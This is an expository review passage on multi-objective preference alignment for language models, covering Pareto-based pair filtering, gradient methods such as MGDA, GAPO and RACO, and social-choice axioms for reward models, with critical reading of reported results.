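### How much the filter discards

To find out how much information the filter was losing, Xu and colleagues went through the logs of two GD²PO training runs with four responses per prompt. One run used rewards for correctness and length, and the other added a reward for format. Of the responses the filter removed, 88.42% in the first run and 86.67% in the second had a consistent comparison with at least one other response in their group.

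| Removed responses that | Two rewards | Three rewards |
|---|---|---|
| only dominate others | 13.63% | 15.17% |
| dominate some and lose to others | 30.95% | 27.54% |
| are only dominated | 43.83% | 43.96% |
| have no consistent comparison | 11.58% | 13.33% |

These high percentages are less surprising than they look. If two continuous rewards are independent, a response above the median on one and below it on the other would still dominate, or be dominated by, at least one of three random responses about 73% of the time. Exact ties on length or correctness raise the figure further.

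The table also shows that the recovered comparisons count against a removed response more often than in its favour. But some removed responses were good. In the two runs, 23.22% and 27.33% of the removed responses matched the correct tool calls exactly.

### GPDPO's test results

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 3,920 tool-use examples. Each of the 200 training steps used 512 prompts, with four responses per prompt. The 597 test questions come from API-Bank, a tool-use benchmark. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

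| Model and rewards | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO | GPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, two rewards | 60.47% | 60.97% | 62.48% | 64.99% |
| 1.7B, three rewards | 59.80% | 61.14% | 62.48% | 63.32% |
| 4B, two rewards | 64.82% | 65.49% | 64.66% | 66.00% |
| 4B, three rewards | 64.15% | 62.31% | 63.32% | 65.33% |

GPDPO came first every time, but its leads over the next best method were only 15, 5, 3 and 7 questions. Each figure again comes from a single evaluation, and sampling error on 597 questions is about two percentage points, so the smaller leads could easily be chance. The lead for the small model with two rewards has more support, because Xu and colleagues also tried values of λ from 0.05 to 0.2 there, and GPDPO scored between 63.15% and 64.99%, always above GD²PO.

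When they ranked responses by total reward instead of dominance to form the pairs, accuracy fell to 61.81%, lower than GD²PO achieved without any pairs. If this result holds up, extra comparisons help only when the rewards agree on them. The result is a little odd, though, because the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3 and the length reward only from 0 to 1, so the total should mostly follow correctness. It isn't obvious why training on it would make the model less accurate.

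Conflicts between rewards became rarer during GPDPO training than with the other methods. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the recovered comparisons reduce conflict. Part of the decline may simply be due to ties, because rewards can't conflict when responses tie on them, and nearly all the responses eventually pass the format check and reach the maximum length reward.

### Training on the conflicts

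Vu and colleagues instead train on conflicting pairs. Their method, OGC-DPO, is for developers who can afford only a limited number of labels. In each round, the model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. The developer then buys 300 labels, each recording which response in one pair is better on one objective.

The method chooses labels by estimating how much each would change the model. Let q be the probability, implied by the current model, that the first response is better, and let p_k be the estimated probability that a label on objective k would favour the first response. A possible label's score is |q − p_k| multiplied by a measure of how much the resulting update would differ from earlier updates for that objective.

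This score is why the method selects so many conflicting pairs. Suppose helpfulness labels would favour the first response with probability 0.9 and harmlessness labels with probability 0.2. Any value of q differs from at least one of these probabilities by 0.35 or more. When the two sets of labels agree on a pair, both differences can fall close to zero once the model has learned the preference.

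Vu and colleagues then excluded conflicting pairs and used the same budget on agreeing ones. Average reward fell in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. For two of the models, the drop was larger on PKU-SafeRLHF than on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer.

The consistency is impressive, but average reward is a lenient measure for a Pareto method. It weights the objectives equally, so a large gain in helpfulness can raise the average even if harmlessness falls slightly. Training on a conflicting pair can produce this trade-off, which a Pareto rule would not count as an improvement. The same reward models also supplied the training labels and scored the final responses. However, Vu and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge to compare OGC-DPO with other ways of choosing labels, and OGC-DPO had the highest win rate in six of the nine settings.

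Excluding every conflict also removes trivial disagreements, like the one between two nearly identical refusals, along with serious ones. Vu and colleagues distinguish "informative" from "uninformative" conflicts in their examples, but didn't test a filter that removes only the uninformative ones. A tolerance would be an obvious way to build one.

OGC-DPO uses no Pareto rule and doesn't treat ties separately. Its simulated labeller picks a response at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, so when two responses score equally, each has a 50% chance of being picked. The labels can form a cycle because different pairs may be labelled on different objectives. The training step keeps a separate loss for each objective and combines the gradients, so it doesn't treat the labels as a single ranking.

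### Telling the model which objective won

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, deal with conflicts by including them in the model's instructions. They train image generators on pairs of images with five signals: a person's overall preference and four automatic scores for qualities such as beauty and how well the image matches the prompt.

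During training, the model receives each pair of images with a list of whether the first image wins, loses or ties on each signal. Suppose image 1 is more beautiful and image 2 matches the prompt better. The model learns to prefer image 1 under the condition "beauty: win, match: lose" and image 2 under the reverse condition. These preferences don't conflict because they apply under different conditions. Users of the finished model can ask for "win" on every signal.

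Jang and colleagues divide each automatic score into 100 fixed bins and count two images as tied on a score if they fall into the same bin. Binned scores rank images consistently, so a cycle could occur under a single condition only if people's preferences were cyclic and the condition showed no winner on any automatic score.

Jang and colleagues also ran the most useful comparison of conflicting and agreeing pairs. Removing every pair with a conflict left 18% of their dataset, so they used that amount of data in every comparison. The table shows how often the trained model's images beat those of the original model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over six automatic measures.

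| Training pairs | Ordinary DPO | DPO with conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 67% | 81% |
| Agreeing pairs only | 79% | not reported |
| Conflicting pairs only | 59% | 77% |

Ordinary DPO did much better when trained on pairs where the preference signals agreed than on pairs where they conflicted. With conditions added, a model trained only on conflicting pairs did almost as well as ordinary DPO trained on agreeing pairs. Its training data contained no response that won on every signal, but it still responded well when asked for one.

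Some of this advantage comes from other parts of the method. The conditioned models have extra components and first go through supervised training, and a longer version of that supervised training alone reached 73%. Four of the six measures were also training signals. On the measure of how well images match their prompts, ordinary DPO with agreeing pairs did best, at 63% against 58% for conditioned training on the random sample. Nobody has shown that the approach works equally well for text.

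### How far the results disagree

The methods differ in more than their attitude to conflicts, as the table shows.

| Method | What happens to a conflicting pair | Rule | Ties | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Consistency* | dropped | weak or strong, depending on ties | exclude the pair under the weak rule | none from scores |
| SIPO | replaced with a better response | weak | tied HelpSteer pairs excluded | none |
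| ParetoHqD | both responses can stay | strong, across prompts | same layer | no pairs |
| GDPO | decided by a weighted sum | none | equal totals | none within a group |
| GD²PO | used only if both responses pass the filter | strong, against the group's average | neutral | no pairs |
| GPDPO | left undecided | strong | exact | none |
| OGC-DPO | labelled one objective at a time | none | coin toss | possible |
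| DPO with conditions | taught in both directions | none | same bin | only if human preferences are cyclic |

Differences in training method explain much of the apparent disagreement. In the image experiments, conflicting pairs from the same dataset were poor training data for ordinary DPO, which agrees with Li and colleagues, but good training data for a method that kept the objectives separate. OGC-DPO also keeps them separate. Because it acquires one label at a time, it may train on only one side of a conflict, in which case there is no opposing signal to cancel it.

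GPDPO's results are consistent with this. GPDPO never trains on A–B, so its success doesn't show whether that pair would have been useful. Its success does suggest that removing a whole response wastes more information than removing a pair, since the preference signals may conflict when a response is compared with one rival but clearly favor it over another.

The experiments of Li and colleagues and Vu and colleagues are harder to reconcile. Both held the amount of data fixed and varied the share of conflicting pairs, but they got opposite results. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues used existing pairs, many of which the model had yet to learn from, while Vu and colleagues generated new pairs in every round and looked for ones that the current model got wrong. Excluding conflicts may have left Vu and colleagues with agreeing pairs that the model already ranked correctly. The two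 groups also used different models, losses and measures of success, and neither varied these one at a time.

These studies all replaced agreeing pairs with conflicting ones or the reverse, so their results don't show whether a developer who already has both kinds should use them all. A better test would start with a fixed set of agreeing pairs and add conflicting ones, first with a single overall label and then with a label for each objective.

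How a method handles conflicting pairs matters most for prompts that invite harm. Suppose one response gives a senator's home address and the other refuses. A filter that keeps only agreeing pairs would drop this pair, and GPDPO would leave it undecided. SIPO would need a response that scores as more helpful than the address and more harmless than the refusal, and there may not be one. The model would then have to learn to refuse from other examples.

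## Improving a whole model on several objectives at once

Leaving some pairs of responses undecided matters less if the aim is a model that does better on average. A developer with that aim can apply a Pareto rule to whole models. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) say that one model dominates another if its average loss is no higher on any objective and lower on at least one. When reward models score the responses, the comparison uses average scores over many prompts, and higher is better.

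### A better model can give worse responses

Suppose an old and a new model each answer two prompts. The table gives the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order.

| Prompt | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 2) | (5, 5) |
| Second | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Average | (2, 2) | (3, 3) |

The new model dominates the old one, but its response to the second prompt is worse on both objectives. If the new model scored (5, 1) on the first prompt and (1, 5) on the second, the strong rule would leave both pairs of responses undecided, but the new model would still dominate because its averages would remain (3, 3).

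Checking whether one model dominates another requires no weights on the objectives, but the result depends on the mix of prompts. In the table, the new model dominates only if prompts like the first make up more than a quarter of the test set, and the old model dominates if they make up less.

### Finding a step that improves every objective

A model has billions of parameters, too many to search through every possible setting, so training changes them in small steps. The gradient of objective i, written g_i, lists how fast the average score on that objective changes as each parameter increases. A small step of size η in direction d changes that score by about η(g_i · d), where the dot product g_i · d multiplies matching entries and adds the results. A direction improves every objective if all these dot products are positive.

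The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA; Désidéri, 2012) finds an update direction that improves every objective, if one exists. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) adapted it to neural networks that learn several tasks. Each update has four steps.

1. Compute the gradient of each objective.
2. Consider every weighted average of the gradients, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. These averages form the gradients' convex hull. With two gradients, the hull is the line segment between their endpoints.
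3. Find the shortest vector in the hull.
4. If its length is more than zero, move the parameters a little in that direction. If its length is zero, stop.

The third step solves

$$\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_M} \left\| \sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i g_i \right\|^2 \quad \text{with } \alpha_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

If d is the shortest vector in the hull, then g_i · d is at least ‖d‖² for every objective. Otherwise, moving slightly from d towards g_i would give a shorter vector that is still in the hull. A small enough step along d therefore raises every score. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025; a different team from SIPO's) prove that all objectives with a positive weight rise at the same rate.

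A model with only two parameters might have a helpfulness gradient of (5, 1) and a harmlessness gradient of (−1, 1). The segment between them is horizontal, and its closest point to the origin is (0, 1), which weights the two gradients by 1/6 and 5/6. A step in that direction raises both scores at a rate of 1. A step along the equally weighted average, (2, 1), raises helpfulness at a rate of 11 but lowers harmlessness at a rate of 1.

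MGDA is still sensitive to units. Multiplying every helpfulness score by five changes the first gradient to (25, 5) and the shortest vector to about (−0.17, 1.13). In the original units, helpfulness now rises at a rate of 0.26 and harmlessness at 1.30. Both scores still improve, but the change of units has altered how the improvement is divided between them, even though it would not affect any Pareto comparison.

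The guarantee also applies only to exact gradients. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) notes that these are often unavailable or require too much computation, so developers estimate them from samples. A step that improves every objective on one batch of prompts may therefore make one of them worse overall.

### Where the search stops

MGDA stops when the model is Pareto stationary, meaning no direction raises every objective at once. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) gives an equivalent definition, in which the gradients sum to zero when multiplied by some set of non-negative weights that add up to 1.

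For smooth objectives, every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto stationary, but a stationary model may be far from optimal, for example at a local peak when a much better model exists elsewhere. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024) explains that, for neural networks, these gradient methods guarantee only a stationary model. *Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent* (2021) points out that where they stop also depends on where training starts.

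MGDA can stop too early when responses tie on one reward. Suppose one reward is a format check that the model's responses now always pass. The format score is flat, so its gradient is zero. Putting all the weight on format then gives a zero vector, and MGDA stops even if correctness could still improve. *Reconstructing Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Traffic Flow Modeling* (2025) proves that, with two losses, MGDA stops if exactly one has a zero gradient, while a weighted sum that gives the other loss any weight would continue.

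MGDA applies the weak Pareto rule to training steps. It requires every objective to improve, so it takes no step when one objective is flat. A method based on the strong rule would ignore the flat objective and improve the others.

But leaving out a flat objective isn't always safe, because the gradient is also zero at a peak, where any move lowers the score. If the model is already as harmless as it can be, stopping may be correct because every gain in helpfulness would reduce harmlessness. To tell a peak from a plateau, a developer would have to check the score after a trial step.

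Nearly flat objectives cause a milder version of the problem. The shortest vector in the hull can't be longer than the shortest gradient, so one such objective makes every update small.

### Rescaling and correcting the gradients

Li and colleagues designed GAPO to stop objectives with small gradients from dominating the update. It divides each gradient by a power of its own length before looking for the shortest vector:

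$$g_i^{N} = \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^{p}}$$

With p = 1, all the gradients have length 1, so changing an objective's units no longer affects the direction. With p = 2, the longest gradients become the shortest, and the update favours objectives that still have steep slopes. Neither version can rescale a zero gradient, because that would require dividing by zero.

With two objectives and p = 1, the shortest vector is always halfway between the two rescaled gradients. GAPO then rescales the gradients to equal length and adds them, so the search for weights has no effect. All the experiments in the GAPO paper used two objectives.

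RACO, the method of Chen and colleagues, works with DPO losses, so it needs no reward models. It starts from g₀, the average of the objectives' gradients under the user's weights. It then adds a correction of length c‖g₀‖, where c is between 0 and 1, to help the objective that is doing worst. The correction points along a second weighted average of the gradients, with weights that RACO calculates at every step.

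This correction comes from an earlier method, conflict-averse gradient descent. Chen and colleagues found that it can give too much weight to an objective the user cares little about, so RACO clips each correction weight to be no higher than the user's weight for that objective. If the user's weights are 80/20 and the correction weights are 30/70, clipping changes the correction weights to 30/20. The correction is then split 60/40 between the two objectives.

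The next table gives the rate at which each score changes under these methods in the two-parameter example, for a step of length 1.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 50/50 | +4.9 | −0.4 |
| Weighted sum, 80/20 | +5.1 | −0.7 |
| MGDA | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | +2.4 | +0.7 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | +3.6 | +0.3 |
| RACO, 50/50, c = 0.4 | +4.0 | +0.1 |
| RACO, 80/20, c = 0.4 | +4.5 | −0.2 |

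MGDA and GAPO improve both objectives. RACO does so at equal weights, but at 80/20 it only reduces the loss of harmlessness.

Chen and colleagues prove that RACO's training approaches a model that is both stationary for the user-weighted loss and Pareto stationary. The first property implies the second, because the user's weights make the gradients cancel. The theorem therefore guarantees no better stopping point than an ordinary weighted sum does, so any advantage must come from the path RACO takes to get there.

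### Results for GAPO and RACO

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on PKU-SafeRLHF. To save memory, they calculated the update direction from only the last layer's gradients. The table gives average scores on test prompts from the same dataset.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
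| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Both versions of GAPO (p = 1 and p = 2) dominate MGDA, Safe RLHF and the starting model, but neither dominates the other. The same reward models were used for training and testing, which may inflate the scores of every trained model. When Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge, the p = 1 version again beat Safe RLHF, but the p = 2 version did much worse than it had on the reward models' scores.

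They also reported good results on HH-RLHF, where they tested helpfulness on 6,240 prompts and harmlessness on a separate 2,312. Because the two sets of prompts were different, the average scores can't show whether any single response was both helpful and harmless.

Chen and colleagues compared RACO with two other methods that need no reward model, one of them a plain weighted sum of DPO losses. For Reddit summaries, the objectives were quality and brevity, which conflicted on 60% of the pairs. RACO gave the best trade-offs on both models tested. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, it was the only method that improved brevity as well as quality.

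The results for helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails were less clear. GPT-5.1 judged the responses and was told to put harmlessness first. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won all eight comparisons, with win rates of 53% to 77%. At equal weights, it won only five of the eight. When harmlessness had the larger weight, RACO scored slightly lower on harmlessness than the other methods but much higher on helpfulness. Every win rate matches a whole or half number of wins out of 83, which suggests that there were only 83 test prompts. If so, a lead of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

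### Giving less weight to nearly finished objectives

MGDA gives a nearly flat objective a large say in the update, and saturation-aware reweighting does the opposite. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, start from GDPO, which normalises each reward separately before adding them. They then multiply each objective's weight w_k by a factor that shrinks as its average reward approaches the maximum:

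$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

Here s_k is the average reward in the batch as a share of the possible range, and γ controls the strength of the effect. Suppose the average format reward is at 95% of its range and the average correctness reward is at 30%. With equal starting weights and γ = 1, correctness counts 14 times as much as format. If all the responses to a prompt get the same format reward, their format advantages are zero, but training continues on correctness.

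The method doesn't protect objectives that have already improved. Wang and colleagues show that the update pushes objective a downwards when

$$\sum_{k \ne a} \tilde{w}_k\, g_a \cdot g_k < -\tilde{w}_a \|g_a\|^2$$

A nearly finished objective has a small weight, so the right-hand side is close to zero and opposing gradients can easily outweigh it. This may be acceptable for a format objective but is riskier for harmlessness.

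In mathematics tests with rewards for correctness, length and sometimes format, the method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, but a larger share of its responses exceeded the length limit in 10 of the 15.

The coding results depend heavily on the rule used to compare models. Programs were scored on the share of tests they passed and on whether they ran without errors.

| Benchmark | Tests passed, against GDPO | Programs with errors, against GDPO | Strong rule |
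|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | higher | more | undecided |
| CodeContests | higher | equal (15.5%) | reweighting first |
| Codeforces | higher | more | undecided |
| TACO | lower | more | GDPO first |

The weak rule would leave CodeContests undecided too. Wang and colleagues count three improvements out of four because they treat passing tests as the main objective.

### Ignoring some losses

*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods like MGDA and GAPO are too cautious. A model can get stuck where every small step that helps one objective hurts another, even though accepting a temporary loss would lead to a better model. The paper's method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, reduces the penalty for making one objective worse if the others improve enough.

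The method calculates an advantage A_k on each objective k and a weighted total S of the advantages on the other objectives. If A_k is negative and S is not, it multiplies A_k by

$$m_k = 2\,\sigma(-S/\tau)$$

where τ is a temperature. In all other cases, the multiplier is 1. With two objectives, S is simply the advantage on the other one.

The multiplier depends on how much the other objectives gain, but not on the size of the loss. Suppose a response that reveals a senator's address has an advantage of 0.5 on helpfulness and −3 on harmlessness. At equal weights, the ordinary sum is −1.25, so training would make the response less likely. Tan and colleagues got their best results with τ between 0.01 and 0.05. At 0.05, the harmlessness loss is multiplied by about 0.0001 and the sum becomes about 0.25, so training makes the response more likely. A modest gain on one objective can therefore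 cancel almost any loss on another, which a Pareto rule would not allow.

The definition of being stuck is also too broad. It covers any stationary model where letting one objective fall would allow the others to gain, which is true at most genuine trade-offs. For example, a model might have one parameter x and two scores, −(x − 1)² and −(x + 1)². With equal weights, the slopes cancel at x = 0, so the model is stationary, and letting the second score fall would raise the first. The definition therefore counts the model as stuck at x = 0, even though that point is Pareto-optimal.

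In tests on HH-RLHF, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, against 5.18 and 8.87 for GAPO. It therefore dominated GAPO on average, despite the losses tolerated in training. But a model can do better on average and still fail in the way the senator example illustrates, and tolerated losses can build up over many steps. Tan and colleagues prove that the leniency fades as training settles, though they acknowledge that it might stay active for a long time.

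The temperature τ also implicitly weights the objectives. In a test with humour and helpfulness, raising τ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the humour score from 0.97 to 1.69 and reduced the helpfulness score from 1.71 to 0.83. This reversed the balance between the objectives, while the total stayed almost the same.

### Choosing a point on the Pareto front

A Pareto rule usually leaves several models. Wang and colleagues measured correctness and length rewards for a reasoning model before training and after ten kinds of training. The strong rule eliminates three of the eleven versions. None of the other eight dominates another, and their rewards range from 0.448 for correctness and 0.997 for length to 0.540 for correctness and 0.899 for length.

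The usual way to choose a model is to weight the objectives. As with single responses, choosing by a weighted sum gives a Pareto-optimal model if all the weights are positive. Lee and colleagues point out that if a weight is zero, the model may be only weakly Pareto-optimal.

Positive weights can't always reach every Pareto-optimal model. If three models have the scores from the ParetoHqD example, (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1), weighted sums miss the middle one, but a Chebyshev score can pick it. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, write it as

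$$\max_\theta \min_i \lambda_i\big(J_i(\theta) - z_i\big)$$

where J_i is a model's average score on objective i, λ_i is the weight and z_i is an ideal score that no model exceeds. The formula finds each model's largest weighted shortfall from the ideal and picks the model for which it is smallest.

| Model | Weighted sum, 50/50 | Chebyshev score, ideal (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
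| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The Chebyshev score can give two models the same score even when one dominates the other. For example, a model at (0.4, 0.6) would score −0.3, the same as the one at (0.4, 0.4). A developer can break such ties with a weighted sum.

Zhong and colleagues prove that both formulas can recover the whole Pareto front if the model can represent any probability distribution over responses and training always finds the best score. In that case, weighted sums don't miss the middle of the front, because a model can mix strategies. If it answers like the first model half the time and like the third the other half, it averages (0.5, 0.5), which dominates (0.4, 0.4).

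Mixing improves the averages but may be a bad way for a model to behave. For example, a model that reveals a senator's address half the time and refuses otherwise could have decent average scores on both objectives.

### One model for many sets of weights

Training a separate model for every set of objective weights takes a lot of compute. Panacea was an early attempt to cover the whole Pareto front with one language model. It adds small trainable matrices to each layer and reserves a few of their entries for the user's objective weights. During training, it draws these weights at random and rewards the model according to them. A user can then change the balance between objectives without further training. Zhong and colleagues tested it with up to ten objectives.

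Later methods often put the user's preferences in the prompt. Rewards-in-Context specifies a target score for each objective, so developers need to know the range of each reward. MO-ODPO states each objective's weight in text and trains with DPO.

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, also states the weights in text, with instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." They found that the best way to sample weights during training depends on the objectives. Sampling mostly balanced weights worked for helpfulness and harmlessness, but left much of the front uncovered for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO therefore keeps adjusting the sampling towards the weights on which the current model scores worst. It produced the best front on most of their tasks and took 8.95 GPU-hours to train, less than half as many as any alternative.

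Some weightings of the objectives may have a lower maximum score than others, so training the model more on a low-scoring weighting may gain little.

### Priority orders and the worst objective

A strict priority order avoids numerical weights, for example by ranking models on harmlessness and using helpfulness only to break ties. The top model is Pareto-optimal, and the ranking has no cycles. But average scores almost never tie, so helpfulness would rarely affect the ranking. In the GAPO experiments, the model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts.

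Adding a tolerance, such as treating harmlessness scores within 0.5 of each other as tied, gives helpfulness more influence but can create cycles, even with two objectives.

| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 |

A ranks above B and B above C on helpfulness, while C ranks above A on harmlessness. The Pareto rule with a tolerance can produce a cycle only when there are at least three objectives.

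A fixed minimum level of harmlessness avoids this problem. Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, adjusting the weight on harm during training to meet that limit. But harmlessness stops mattering once the model meets the limit. Li and colleagues suspect this is why the method improved harmlessness so little in their tests, where the starting model already nearly met the limit. The average can also meet the limit while many individual responses don't. Safe RLHF's average harmlessness of 1.83 was on the safe side of zero, but 31.6% of its responses were harmful.

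Another option is to maximise the score on the worst objective. This requires a common zero point across objectives, but Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point. In the phishing example, response A scores 11.81 for helpfulness and 12.31 for harmlessness, so its worst score is 11.81, the highest worst score of the three responses. Subtracting 20 from every harmlessness score leaves every preference probability unchanged, but response B now has the highest worst score, at −5.06. This shift would not change how a weighted sum ranks the responses.

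### Do the weights come back?

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that multi-objective methods only postpone the problem of weighing values against each other. A Pareto front can represent several values without ranking them, but a system that acts has to follow one policy. Choosing that policy requires an implicit weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or human judgement. Spizzirri thinks an implicit weighting brings back the common measure the method was meant to avoid, an arbitrary choice can't be said to follow human values, and people can't judge every decision.

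These methods still depend on weights or other choices that affect the result. RACO uses the user's weights and a constant c, which Chen and colleagues set between 0.4 and 0.8 depending on the model. Saturation-aware reweighting requires starting weights, a range for each reward and a value for γ. MGDA has no explicit weights, but the objectives' units and the starting point affect which solution it reaches.

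His objection to human judgement is weaker when the choice is between models. Having a person decide every hard choice between responses would be slow, but a developer chooses a model only once per training run and can compare finished versions. Wang and colleagues found that raising γ from 0.75 to 1 increased correctness from 0.533 to 0.540 but lowered the length reward from 0.923 to 0.899, and they chose 0.75. That choice implies something about how much they valued brevity, but they didn't have to quantify it before seeing the results.

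Spizzirri also argues that any fixed choice will stop fitting as AI systems change the world they operate in, so developers would need to revisit it. Letting users set the weights would avoid a single fixed choice, and this works well for humour or length. But if users could also set the weight for harmlessness, someone with a dangerous request could choose 100% helpfulness and 0% harmlessness. The developer would have to set a minimum weight for harmlessness, which means deciding how much helpfulness is worth giving up to prevent harm.

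## When the signals come from many people

Developers who choose one policy for everybody have to combine different people's judgements as well as different objectives. Under the weak Pareto rule, if every annotator ranks A above B, the group should too. Researchers mostly use this rule to test a trained reward model, not to select training comparisons. The model learns from every label, including those on disputed pairs, and passes if it scores A above B whenever all the annotators prefer A.

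Bradley–Terry training passes this test if the reward model can give each response any score and every annotator labels every pair, because it then ranks responses by Borda count. If everyone prefers A to B, anyone who prefers B to C also prefers A to C. A therefore does at least as well as B against every other response and wins every comparison with B, so its Borda score is higher.

But a reward model also has to score responses that nobody has labelled, so it calculates scores from features that responses share. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a model that does this can score one response above another even when everyone prefers the other.

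### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues call their setting linear social choice. Each response has d numerical features, x₁ to x_d, and its reward must be a weighted sum of them:

$$r_\theta(x) = \theta_1 x_1 + \dots + \theta_d x_d$$

Each annotator ranks all the responses without ties, using a reward of the same form with their own weights. Training then looks for a single set of weights that minimises

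$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{a \ne b} n_{ab}\,\ell\big(r_\theta(b) - r_\theta(a)\big)$$

where n_ab is the number of annotators who prefer a to b. Setting ℓ(t) = log(1 + eᵗ) gives the Bradley–Terry loss.

The theorem covers any loss that is strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing, provided it falls below ℓ(0) somewhere. This class also includes the hinge and exponential losses. For every loss in it, there are responses and annotators for which training scores B above A even though everyone prefers A. These losses also fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires training to match the majority on every pair whenever a linear reward can do so. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof but confirmed that it can be corrected.

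Four responses are enough for a reversal. Suppose two annotators care only about detail and a third cares only about plain language. Each labels all six pairs. The last column gives the scores from the best Bradley–Terry fit, with K set to zero.

| Response | Detail | Plain language | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 52 | −0.04 |
| K | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| L | 5 | 30 | 0.36 |
| M | 50 | 0 | 0.83 |

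J is better than K on both features, so all three annotators prefer it, yet the model gives J only a 49% chance of beating K. Both learned weights are negative, although no annotator dislikes either feature.

L causes the trouble because the labels record which response won but not by how much. L beats K by two votes to one, just as M does, even though L's lead over K would be a tenth of M's if the reward used only detail. Training raises L's score by penalising plain language, where L is 20 points below K, which also lowers J's score. The unanimous labels on J and K counteract this penalty only weakly, because the two responses are so similar that changing the weights barely affects the gap between their scores.

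A reward model that could score each response separately would put J above K, and any weighted sum of the two features with positive weights would too. The reversal occurs only when the reward is restricted and is fit to labels that omit the size of each win.

### Larger models and better data

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) applies the result to objectives by treating each principle, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as a voter. Hollender and Kraiczy think the Pareto condition matters more here than with many annotators, because a few principles will agree more often than a large group of people.

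They also prove that the problem remains with more flexible rewards. This holds for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks that have one hidden layer with any fixed width of at least two units, if their parameters stay within a suitable limit. The proof fixes the size of the model first and then constructs a dataset on which it fails, whereas a developer with a fixed dataset can use a larger model. In a language-model reward model, training usually changes the features as well as the final weights. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their result extends to transformers, the networks behind language models.

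Changing the data can help. In the linear model, a comparison affects training through the difference between the two responses' features. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that when at least two voters have different preferences, training respects every unanimous preference if these differences have equal length and point evenly in all directions. In the example, the difference between M and K is about 71 units long, while the difference between J and K is about 2. Dividing each difference by its length before calculating the loss raises J's predicted chance of beating K from 49% to 77%.

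Equal lengths are easy to impose, but covering all directions evenly may require new comparisons. The guarantee also doesn't extend to pairwise majority consistency, which training can still fail under these ideal conditions.

### A rule that enforces unanimity

One possible fix is to train on the majority's choice for each pair, as Xiao and colleagues propose for finding a Condorcet winner. Ge and colleagues show that, in the linear model, this restores pairwise majority consistency but not the Pareto condition. No rule that uses only the majority's direction on each pair can guarantee the Pareto condition in that model, because such a rule treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one.

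Their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (LCPO), treats unanimous preferences as constraints.

1. Count how many other responses each response beats by majority. This is its Copeland score.
2. List every pair on which all the annotators agree.
3. For first place, take the response with the highest Copeland score that some linear reward can rank first while respecting every pair on the list.
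4. Fill each later place in the same way, keeping the earlier places fixed.

In the example, the Copeland scores are 3 for M, 2 for L, 1 for J and 0 for K. A reward based on detail alone also ranks them M, L, J, K, so LCPO returns that ranking.

LCPO satisfies the Pareto condition and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks a response first if most annotators do, and keeps a first-place response there if an annotator moves it up. Computing the ranking takes at most about m² small linear programs for m responses. But LCPO can produce the same ranking for two separate groups of annotators and a different ranking when the groups are combined.

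Ge and colleagues report no experiments. Micha (2025), one of the team, summarised the work for the AAAI conference under the same title and added no new results.

Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often reversals occur in real data. They used rankings from the Habermas Machine project, in which each person in a group of five ranked four AI-written statements on a topic for deliberation. In each trial, they combined 500 groups' rankings and described each statement by 768 features from a language model. A linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.24% of unanimous preferences and 22.71% of other majority preferences.

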